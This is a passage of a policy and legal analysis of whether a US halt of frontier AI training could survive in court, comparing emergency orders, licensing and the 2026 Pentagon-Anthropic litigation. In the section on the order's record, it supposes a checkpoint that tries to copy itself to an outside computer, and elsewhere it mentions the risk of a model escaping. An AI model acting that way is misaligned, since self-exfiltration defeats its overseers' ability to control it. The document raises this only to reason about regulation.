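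On the same day, the Court upheld, 5–4, a vaccination rule for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health insurance money. The health secretary had long set safety conditions for those facilities, and the Court treated vaccination as another such condition. A regulator enforcing a training licence would similarly be setting conditions for companies it already supervised. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital can refuse federal money, whereas a frontier developer could not refuse the licence and keep training.

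In the latest of these defeats, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" importation. The Court pointed out that the Act lists nine kinds of action without mentioning tariffs or duties, and that no earlier President had found a tariff power in it.

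A halt fits IEEPA better than a tariff does. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs the Act uses to grant power, and Chief Justice John Roberts cited prohibiting transactions as an example of what the Act allows. Much of his reasoning depends on Congress's special control over taxes, which a halt does not involve. But a court that reads the Act this closely would probably also enforce its requirement that a foreign country or national have an interest in the property.

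### Would a halt be a major question?

The government could argue that a six-week halt is too small to be a major question. If it cost each developer about $200 million in idle chips, the industry's direct cost might be one or two billion dollars. The Supreme Court said nearly $50 billion was at stake in the eviction case. The companies would reply that the size of the power matters more than the cost of using it once. An official who can stop all frontier training for six weeks can probably stop it for six years, and Roberts objected to the tariff power partly because it had no limit on amount or duration. The companies probably have the better argument, especially since no President appears to have used IEEPA to stop American companies from developing their own technology at home.

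The doctrine's current weight is less clear. Only Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it in the tariff case. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, and Roberts quoted Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The main dissent, by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wanted an exception for foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". A President who presented the halt as part of an agreement with China could hope for the dissenters' votes. He might also win over someone in Roberts's group, because Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to foreign affairs powers other than tariffs.

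Congress can answer the major questions objection in advance by stating in the law what the regulator may do. A clause that lets it suspend "all licences of a class", even if the holder "has broken no rule", is hard to call vague. A law that mentioned dangerous models without specifying this power would leave room for the objection. The regulator could not expect a judge to accept its reading of such a law, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

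The company might then argue that Congress had violated the Constitution by handing its lawmaking power to someone else. This argument is weak at present. The Supreme Court last struck down a statute on that ground in 1935 and rejected another such challenge in 2025.

TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, has faced both an emergency order and a specific statute. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to ban transactions with its owner. Within three months, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania had blocked key parts of the ban, largely because IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict informational materials. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless the owner sold it, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld that law unanimously. The government was worried about Chinese access to users' data both times, but it won only after Congress had written a law for the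 problem, which took almost four years.

### Clear powers and poor reasons

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Five weeks later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months, idling 33 other rigs. The law let his department suspend operations under a lease if they threatened serious harm. Hornbeck Offshore Services and other companies that supplied the rigs sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman in New Orleans blocked the suspension.

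Feldman thought Salazar had probably acted arbitrarily. One rig had failed, and the department had not explained why that made all the others dangerous. Feldman asked whether one unsafe aeroplane would make every aeroplane unsafe. The department's report had also implied that outside engineers supported the six-month halt, although they had not reviewed that proposal and several opposed it.

The Monday order would be even more vulnerable to this criticism, because Salazar could at least point to a disaster. The AI regulator would be stopping a company whose checkpoints had passed their tests, and it could not cite an accident anywhere in the industry to justify doing so.

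But losing in court did not end Salazar's halt. On 12 July he issued a new moratorium with a fuller explanation, and it lasted until October. Even then, companies needed drilling permits, and it was the end of February 2011 before the department approved the first new well of the kind it had stopped. A licensing regulator would have a similar fallback. If a judge lifted its suspension, the company could finish the current run but could not start the next one without a new permit.

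Offshore wind developers have been more successful. In April 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on Empire Wind, off New York, and let it resume a month later after talks with the state's governor, before any judge had ruled. On 22 August the department stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80 per cent complete. The order mentioned national security but barely explained the concern. Judge Royce Lamberth blocked the order a month later. The developer told him that the delay was costing more than $2 million a day and that it could lose the specialised ship it needed, and he accepted that this harm was irreparable. An AI company with idle chips and a short lead over its rivals could make much the same argument.

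On 22 December the department suspended work on five wind projects for 90 days, this time citing classified Pentagon findings about security risks such as interference with radar. The developers sued in three courts. By 2 February 2026 four judges had let all five projects resume, although the government had offered classified evidence. The rulings were preliminary, so the judges decided only that the developers were likely to win.

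In the Vineyard Wind case, off Massachusetts, the suspension let the company keep running its finished turbines but not complete the rest. Judge Brian Murphy found this irrational if the danger came from operating turbines. A regulator would invite the same criticism if it stopped a training run as too dangerous to continue but let the company keep using the latest checkpoint on internal projects.

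### What two courts made of the case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how judges treat a security claim against an AI developer, and so far two courts have reached opposite results. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes, and challenges under each statute go to a different court.

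Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). She delayed the order by seven days, and lawyers disagreed about whether it affected the designation under the other statute (Breaking Defense, 2026).

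Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government's main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic could switch off or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic's staff said under oath that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

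The government's other conduct counted against it. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, his department was still negotiating a contract with the company. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that the designation violated the statute, was arbitrary, and denied the company a chance to respond.

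The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was much more favourable to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one.

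The result depended heavily on the statutes' wording. The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system. The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" one, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", suggest hostile or deceptive conduct.

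The majority also accepted much weaker evidence than the judges in the drilling and wind cases demanded. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim about tampering with deployed models. The majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" without checking each system that used Claude. If other judges followed this approach, the government could more easily defend a general halt without examining every training run.

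The September ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that a sound decision identifies the threat, weighs alternatives and records the reasons before anyone acts, and that "conclusion first and justification later" is a sign of pretext (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.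 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the California designation is void and the one the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

Even if the ruling stands, it gives limited support for a halt. The Pentagon was deciding what its own systems and contractors could use, and even Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon, agreed that it may choose its own suppliers. A halt would stop a company from using its own equipment for its own purposes. The government would not be acting as a customer, so it could not rely on a customer's freedom to choose suppliers.

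### Hearings, property and speech

The government can usually act before a hearing if waiting would be dangerous. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close surface mines immediately, partly because the owner could quickly ask for temporary relief. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) the Court accepted that New York could suspend a horse trainer's licence for 15 days without a prior hearing after his horse failed a drug test. But the state lost because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. An AI company could make the same complaint if its hearing came after six weeks.

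A licensing law can meet this objection with deadlines like the NRC's, whereas IEEPA sets no timetable for a hearing. The government would also have to show why it could not give notice first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the example of a suspected terrorist group that could move its money before a freeze. The AI equivalent would be a developer that might copy its checkpoint abroad, and officials would need some reason to suspect that particular developer. The D.C. Circuit ruled in August 2026 that, without such urgency, the government must share its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before labelling a company a security risk. That case concerned Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. A month later the same court accepted a hearing after the event for Anthropic because it thought the Pentagon had a legitimate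 need to act quickly.

The Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property. A claim for compensation is unlikely to stop a halt, because the usual remedy is money, which the company would have to seek in a separate court and might not get. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the War Production Board had closed in 1942, because the government had neither occupied nor used them. In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A six-week halt looks mild by comparison, although the claim would be stronger if officials used the company's chips for government work, as they might under the Defense Production Act.

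The company could argue that a halt violates free speech because training a model is a way of creating expression. A court might assume that training is expression and still uphold the halt, much as the Supreme Court assumed that the TikTok law raised a free speech issue and upheld it. If the government's reason has nothing to do with what the model would say, the government must show that the halt serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. An order based on the risk of escape or cyberattack could meet that test, but one based on a model's political opinions almost certainly could not.

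When officials stop only one company, and that company has criticised them, it can make a different speech argument by claiming retaliation, as Anthropic successfully did in California. Anthropic might also have tried this against the June export controls. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and noted at the time that officials reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models, and that Hegseth had publicly celebrated the order. A licensing regulator that applied published standards to every developer would be much harder to accuse of retaliation.

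Export rules also have an exception for widely disseminated software, which the Harvard Law Review compares to IEEPA's protection for informational materials. That exception would not help much with a half-trained model that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Deference and delay

A government lawyer could reasonably reply that judges rarely want responsibility for a catastrophe. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar exercises, even though the noise might harm whales, because it deferred heavily to the admirals' judgement about training. The government could also expect a judge to be cautious about blocking a halt if government experts swore that a model might escape within days. The wind cases suggest that judges are less cautious when the secret evidence does not match the order.

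The lawyer's better argument is that the order may achieve its purpose before a court rules on it. No court ever ruled on the June letter to Anthropic, for example. The table shows how long other orders lasted before a court first ruled against them.

| Order | Date | Days to first adverse ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 21 | An appeals court suspended the ruling; the Supreme Court ended the seizure on 2 June |
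| Drilling moratorium | 28 May 2010 | 25 | Salazar issued a new moratorium on 12 July |
| Vaccine rule | 5 November 2021 | 1 | An appeals court revived the rule in December; the Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022 |
| IEEPA tariffs | 1 February 2025 | 116 | The tariffs continued during the appeal, until the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 |
| Revolution Wind | 22 August 2025 | 31 | Work resumed |
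| Five wind projects | 22 December 2025 | 21 to 42 | Work resumed at each project after its ruling |
| Anthropic designation (California) | 27 February 2026 | 27 | Anthropic won a final ruling in August |

Most of the first rulings came three to six weeks after the order, and an appeal could add much more time. The government collected over $200 billion from the tariffs before they ended, according to The Regulatory Review. In June 2021 Justice Kavanaugh voted to leave the eviction ban in place even though he thought it unlawful, partly because it was due to end in a few weeks. When the CDC imposed a new ban that August, he voted with the majority to end it. A judge could similarly leave a halt in place if it had a fixed six-week limit, although Kavanaugh was also giving the government time to distribute rental aid.

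But a halted training run can resume from its checkpoint. Suppose the company shut the run down on 9 December, two days after the Monday order, and a judge lifted the halt on 1 January, 25 days after the order. The run would finish around 10 February instead of 18 January. That 23-day delay might be enough to test the model properly or finish negotiating an agreement. To prevent the model from being built at all, the government would need an order that could survive a full trial.

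### The record for the Monday order

Officials would need to document their evidence before signing the order if it is to withstand a request for a preliminary injunction. A judge normally reviews the reasons an agency gave when it acted, and later explanations can make the decision look like a pretext, as they did for the Pentagon in California. A licensing regulator would already have much of the evidence in its files.

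| Order | What the file should contain | Likeliest reason to lose |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA order | Evidence of a threat from abroad, the foreign interest in the chips, and why stopping the run would reduce the threat | The developer has no significant foreign lender or owner |
| Defense Production Act order | A defence need for the computing and a real job ready to run | The government has no use for the chips |
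| Licence suspension for cause | Test results or an incident at that company, why a prior hearing would take too long, and what would allow a restart | The evidence is out of date, or the company has fixed the problem |
| General licence suspension | A danger common to every run or a signed agreement, why milder steps would fail, and an end date | The reasons fit some developers but not others |

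An order for cause is easier to defend because the judge can decide it on one set of facts. If the latest checkpoint tried to copy itself to an outside computer, the regulator can present the logs and ask for a few weeks to investigate. A general halt also stops careful developers, whose lawyers will ask why the regulator could not inspect each run, or stop only those that failed a test. The costs are also much larger, and the government could no longer say they were limited to a single company.

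The developers could sue in different courts, as the wind companies did, and the government would have to win every case. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should normally protect only the people who sued, but it left open whether courts can still set aside an agency's whole order. If one developer won relief only for itself, it could train while its rivals could not. That would defeat a halt meant to end the race between them, and the government would face immediate pressure to let the others train too.

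A general halt does have some advantages. Developers cannot demand individual hearings, and none can easily claim that officials singled it out for its opinions. If the licensing law expressly covered international agreements, the regulator might need little technical evidence. It could show the judge the signed agreement and explain why carrying it out required the suspension. The company's clean test results, which would be its best evidence against a suspension on safety grounds, would then be almost irrelevant.

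Congress could avoid most of these disputes by ordering the halt itself, as the Sanders-Casar bill would with its initial pause. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress, and the major questions doctrine does not apply when Congress has made the decision. The company would have only its constitutional claims, and the TikTok ruling favours the government on those.

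## Which route is more legitimate, and how can each be abused?

A halt can survive in court and still look like an abuse of power. To be legitimate, it must give even people who dislike it good reason to accept it. The company in the Monday example would have such reasons if:

- Congress had authorised this kind of order;
- the company could learn the rules before it spent money on the run;
- officials applied the same rules to its rivals;
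- they explained their decision in public;
- the company got a hearing while it could still make a difference;
- the halt, and the power behind it, had an end.

Emergency orders can have Congress's authority because Congress wrote the emergency statutes. Goitein (2024), in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, compares these statutes to an advance medical directive, since lawmakers decide beforehand what a President may do in a crisis that moves too fast for Congress to respond. Goitein, of the Brennan Center for Justice, accepts that governments need such powers but thinks American presidents can declare emergencies too easily and prolong them too long.

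### Who declares an emergency, and who ends it?

*The Law of the Exception* (2004), by the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, uses the Roman Republic as a model of limited emergency power. The Senate judged that the danger was serious enough, a consul named a dictator, and the dictator had to step down within six months. The dictator could not declare the emergency or extend his term. Modern democracies more often use ordinary statutes to give the executive temporary powers. In the United States, the President can declare the emergency, use the powers and renew the declaration every year.

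Writing after the September 11 attacks, Ackerman (2004) thought a government must be free to act quickly to calm the public and prevent a second attack. But in *The Emergency Constitution* he also feared that politicians would use a moment of panic to impose lasting restrictions, and he did not trust judges to stop them. He wanted Congress to replace the American system with a law that made emergencies progressively harder to extend. The executive could act alone for about a week, and a simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would need 60, then 70, then 80 per cent of the vote.

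Under that scheme, a President could halt the Monday run for its remaining six weeks with one ordinary vote in Congress, but a year-long halt would eventually need four-fifths of Congress to support it. This rising threshold suits a terrorist attack, after which the panic fades, better than it suits AI, where the danger may grow as models improve. If the government wanted a long halt, Ackerman's scheme would push it to ask Congress for an ordinary law.

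### Emergencies that outlive the crisis

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because a Senate committee had found four outdated states of emergency still in force. Roosevelt had declared one of them in 1933 to close the banks. Another dated from the Korean War, and the government was using it to fight in Vietnam.

As first written, the National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses, without the President's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn executive action that way. Congress amended the Act in 1985 so that the President can veto a resolution ending an emergency. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 senators can keep an emergency in force.

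In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden had already promised to end it the following month. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which runs to June 2026, lists no other emergency ended by Congress.

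Presidents had declared 79 national emergencies by May 2024, according to Goitein, and 43 were still in effect. The average emergency had lasted nearly a decade. By June 2026 the total had reached 91, and in the preceding year President Trump had renewed 24 emergencies more than ten years old. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Of the 79 emergencies, 72 existed mainly to impose economic sanctions on foreigners, and Congress has long accepted this as ordinary foreign policy. Presidents usually ended other kinds of emergency, or let them expire, once the danger had passed. But the President would probably base a halt on IEEPA, the statute that supports most of the long-lived sanctions.

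Routine use of emergency powers also makes the President's stated reasons harder to believe. In 2015 President Obama declared that the situation in Venezuela was an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the United States, as IEEPA requires. When Venezuela's president protested, one of Obama's advisers explained that the wording was a formality and that the White House did not really think the country threatened national security. A President who used the same wording to stop a training run would have to persuade people that he meant it.

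A President can also use an old emergency for a new purpose. In 2017 President Trump used the emergency declared after September 11 to deal with a chronic shortage of Air Force pilots. If a President declared an AI emergency to stop the Monday run, a successor could use it years later against a developer he disliked.

### Can politics restrain a President?

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are much less worried. They argue in *The Executive Unbound* that only the executive has the information and speed to manage a crisis, so legislators and judges will defer to it regardless of the statutes. In their view, politics restrains presidents better than law does. Presidents need public support and credibility to get much done, so they have reason to show good faith, for example by publishing their evidence or giving members of the other party a role.

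According to Goitein, presidents have left nearly 70 per cent of their national emergency powers unused, although the law did little to restrain them. Healy (2024), who testified at the same Senate hearing, described the powers as a vault whose door had stood open for decades. The President's self-restraint was the only check left, and Healy thought the country had been lucky.

That restraint has since weakened. When Trump declared the border wall emergency, he told reporters, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Biden later tried to use emergency powers to forgive student loans after Congress had failed to act. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts nine emergencies in the first eight months of Trump's second term, and she thinks he declared almost all of them to get around Congress. By June 2026 he had declared 11, as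 many as Biden declared in four years. The average since 1981 had been about seven per four-year term, according to The Spokesman-Review. The increase extends beyond sanctions. Even without IEEPA orders, Lawfare, a site about law and national security, puts Trump on pace for about six and a half times this century's average for a presidential term.

Posner and Vermeule's argument is strongest in the first days of a crisis, when nobody else can act and the whole country is watching. It is weaker when the order affects one unpopular company. Voters notice when a tariff raises prices, but few would notice if the government stopped one developer's training run, and some would be pleased. Politics also can't restrain what the public doesn't know about, and the government could keep much of the evidence for a halt secret.

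### How officials could abuse a licence

Licensing creates a permanent power that officials can abuse without declaring an emergency. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) expects that requiring a regulator to approve AI models would lead to regulatory capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes government approval of AI models on principle.

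Capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The risk is considerable in frontier AI because few people understand the work and a handful of developers employ most of them. A regulator would have to hire from those companies and would probably borrow its standards from them. A large developer can easily pay for hundreds of pages of safety documents, but a new competitor might not be able to. The rules could then protect the established companies from competition even if each one sounded sensible.

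A captured regulator might refuse to suspend its largest licensee, or might suspend a newcomer for a fault it tolerates in everyone else. Londoño raises this danger but doesn't show how likely it is, and no country has yet licensed frontier training for long enough to provide evidence. The NRC's delay at Davis-Besse is a reasonable warning, because worry about the owner's finances influenced the decision.

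Political favouritism is harder to detect in licensing than in an emergency order. If a President shuts down a critic's training run, everyone can see the order and the company can sue. A licensing official can hurt the same company by not acting on its application. Staged licences would increase this risk, because the developer would need permission several times during one run. The law could set deadlines and require written reasons for missing them, but a regulator could still delay a decision by asking for more tests.

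Officials could also use a licence to control a model's output. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, points to President Trump's order against "woke AI" and fears that his administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before letting a company release the model. A training licence would give officials this leverage before the model existed. The law could forbid the regulator to consider lawful speech, and publishing every licence condition would make secret demands harder.

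The power would also tend to spread. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers only large companies today, but computing gets cheaper. If the threshold stayed the same, the regulator might eventually control university research that nobody considered dangerous when Congress passed the law. This could happen sooner if Congress let the regulator lower the threshold.

### Did the June letter create licensing in all but name?

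Many critics of the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models say the United States already has a licensing regime, although no statute created one. The administration's executive order of 2 June stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter about the export controls.

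OpenAI then acted as if it needed permission. After the limited first release of GPT-5.6, it waited until the administration gave it "the green light" for a broad launch, which Axios reported on 8 July. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, objects mainly to the President alone having this power without a statute. It describes how the government could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. The President could also delay one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the public could not rule them out under a secret framework. The think tank accepts that another administration might also have acted against Anthropic's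 models. It proposes giving the President a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn his decision.

*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, is more sympathetic to licensing. It agrees that private companies should not decide alone which risks society must bear, but calls the June controls "the worst version" of a licensing regime because officials acted after the release, on the basis of a jailbreak report, and without agreed thresholds or a formal testing process.

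Londoño dislikes licensing in any form but thinks the government's improvised system may be worse. A licensing agency created by Congress would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals, whereas under the improvised system Anthropic had to negotiate in private. People at libertarian think tanks rarely find anything good in an "FDA for AI", so his comparison deserves some weight. He would prefer a narrower law limited to significant risks.

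The administration can fairly answer, on the narrow legal point, that no federal law forbids an American company to release a frontier model without permission. The Commerce Department required a licence for only two models, and only for foreign access. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement is weak evidence that the system was voluntary. The system did not apply to training, and its effect on companies may be most accurately described as leaving them the legal right to release a model but no assurance that they could exercise it.

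The table applies the conditions for legitimacy to an emergency order, a well-drafted training licence and the June letter.

| Condition | IEEPA emergency order | Well-drafted training licence | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | Yes, where foreigners have an interest in the property | Yes | Disputed, and no court ruled |
| Rules known beforehand | No | Yes, once the regulator has standards | No |
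| Equal treatment | The statute does not require it | Required, though officials may still have favourites | It named only Anthropic's models |
| Public reasons | Broad ones, in the declaration | Detailed ones, in the order | Mostly afterwards, through the press and Congress |
| Hearing | No set date | Within weeks | None, only private talks |
| An end | Renewable every year | A date in the suspension, with renewal only on new findings | "Until further notice"; lifted after 18 days |

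The licence looks much better, but partly because it has never been put into practice. Officials have already used the emergency powers and the June letter, so those can be judged on their record, while nobody has yet tried to evade the licence's rules.

### How the NRC lost some of its independence

A regulator needs good procedures, which Congress can provide, and officials who will follow them when the White House objects. Congress made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) independent for this reason. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit to oversight by the White House budget office. In June, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner with years left in his term.

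Between those events, on 23 May 2025, Trump signed an executive order on the NRC itself. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), told the agency to:

- reorganise and cut staff in consultation with its team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project;
- work with the budget office and other parts of the executive branch to rewrite its regulations, and finish within 18 months;
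- decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a reactor;
- reconsider its radiation limits, in consultation with the Defense and Energy Departments, among others.

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission spokesman said the agency would "comply with WH directives", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Signs Executive Orders to Boost Nuclear Energy, Reduce Oversight*.

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the February and May orders put nuclear safety under political control. The Defense and Energy Departments want reactors built quickly, partly to power AI data centres, so Guerra and Khlaaf do not trust them to help decide how much radiation the public should accept. They also object that the government attacked the scientific basis of the existing radiation limits without offering a tested replacement.

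The administration's case is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but according to the executive order, only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for guarding against tiny risks while ignoring the drawbacks of doing without nuclear power, such as pollution from other fuels. Congress had a similar concern, and in 2024 it told the agency not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. The administration can also argue that presidential control makes the agency more democratic, because voters elect the President but not the NRC's commissioners.

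That argument has some force, but accepting it removes one of the main reasons to prefer a regulator to an emergency order. If the President can tell the regulator what to decide, he controls both routes. He could have it suspend a critic's licence or leave a friend's alone. The company would still get written reasons and a hearing, which has some value, but the person deciding might already have made up his mind.

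The May 2025 order left the NRC's power to shut a reactor in place, but it may have changed what officials must consider before using it. In 1979 the agency's lawyers doubted that it could weigh the country's energy needs, but the order directs it to consider the benefits of nuclear power to "economic and national security" in its licensing and related work. An official who wanted to close five plants over a calculation error might now have to explain why the country could do without their electricity.

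An AI regulator would face similar pressure, since presidents of both parties want American developers to stay ahead of China. ControlAI's bipartisan commission would offer some protection, though the NRC was a bipartisan commission too. The cabinet department in the Sanders-Casar bill would offer less, because its head would serve the President directly.

### Which promise would another government believe?

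Suppose the United States, China and several other countries each promised to halt frontier training if the rest did the same. The other governments would want to know how easily Washington could back out. There is little direct evidence of what would convince them, but they could look at how long American orders and statutes have lasted.

A new President can revoke a predecessor's executive orders on the first day in office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and ended an emergency concerning violence in the West Bank that Biden had renewed six days earlier. He also reinstated the border wall emergency, which he had renewed five days before leaving office in January 2021 and Biden had ended on Inauguration Day.

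During a six-week halt in December 2026, foreign governments would have to worry about the President changing his mind, though not about a new President, since the next inauguration is in January 2029. Trump declared an emergency over trade deficits on 2 April 2025 and imposed tariffs on most of the world. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, he changed that order through 13 later ones, the last on 20 February 2026, the day the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs.

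Emergency orders can last for decades. Every President since Carter has renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran. An order survives if both parties support it. A halt to AI training might gain that support after a disaster, but it would be much less secure if it divided the parties.

A statute is harder to undo. To repeal it, both houses of a new Congress would have to agree, and the Senate's rules would normally require 60 votes to end debate. A President who supported the halt could veto the repeal, and 34 senators would be enough to sustain his veto, as they are when Congress votes to end an emergency he declared.

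Foreign governments would still need to check who can lift the halt. A licensing law that lets a regulator suspend training also lets the regulator allow it again, perhaps at the White House's request. Under such a law, they would know that Washington had the power to keep its promise, but they couldn't be sure it would. A law that orders the halt itself, for a fixed period or until another party breaks the agreement, is a much stronger commitment.

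Even a law of that kind depends on the President to enforce it. Days after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times while he looked for a buyer. China might have welcomed the delay, but its negotiators would have reason to doubt an American official who told them that a halt was secure because it was law.

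Licensing would have a practical advantage here, because inspectors and records from each data centre would give other governments evidence to check. An IEEPA order would produce much less evidence. Since companies would keep their checkpoints, training could resume within hours of a President lifting the order, before foreign governments could respond. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the regulator to give the other countries 60 days' public notice before letting any run restart.

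## What does it cost politically to build a licensing regime in advance?

A training licence would help the government in an emergency only if Congress had created the licensing regime years earlier. Lawmakers would have had to restrict a rich industry over a disaster that had not happened, and they would probably have had to make concessions to win the votes. A President who uses emergency statutes does not need to win those votes first, because earlier Congresses have already passed the statutes.

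### Did earlier regimes come before a disaster?

Nuclear power is the closest example of a licensing regime built in advance. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946, after ten months of argument over whether soldiers or civilians should control the technology. The Act made reactors and their fuel a government monopoly. A second Act, in 1954, let private companies own reactors if they had a licence. The first full-scale nuclear plant that private companies paid for, Dresden in Illinois, opened six years later, in 1960.

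This precedent is less encouraging than it looks. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what the technology could do. The 1954 Act also benefited the companies by opening a business that the law had closed to them. An AI developer can already train any model it likes, so a licensing requirement would only restrict it.

Nuclear companies also wanted protection from liability, because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million and committed the government to covering most of that sum. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had also made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Congress took 20 years to separate those jobs, creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974, but it still acted more than four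 years before the Three Mile Island accident.

Medicines followed the more familiar pattern of regulation after a disaster. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. The next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe. But a company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, a default much like the one in the American AI Security Act.

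Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly over prices, and by the summer of 1962 his bill had been greatly weakened. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a stronger law that October without a dissenting vote. It required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration. The law included Kefauver's safety rules but not his proposals to bring down prices.

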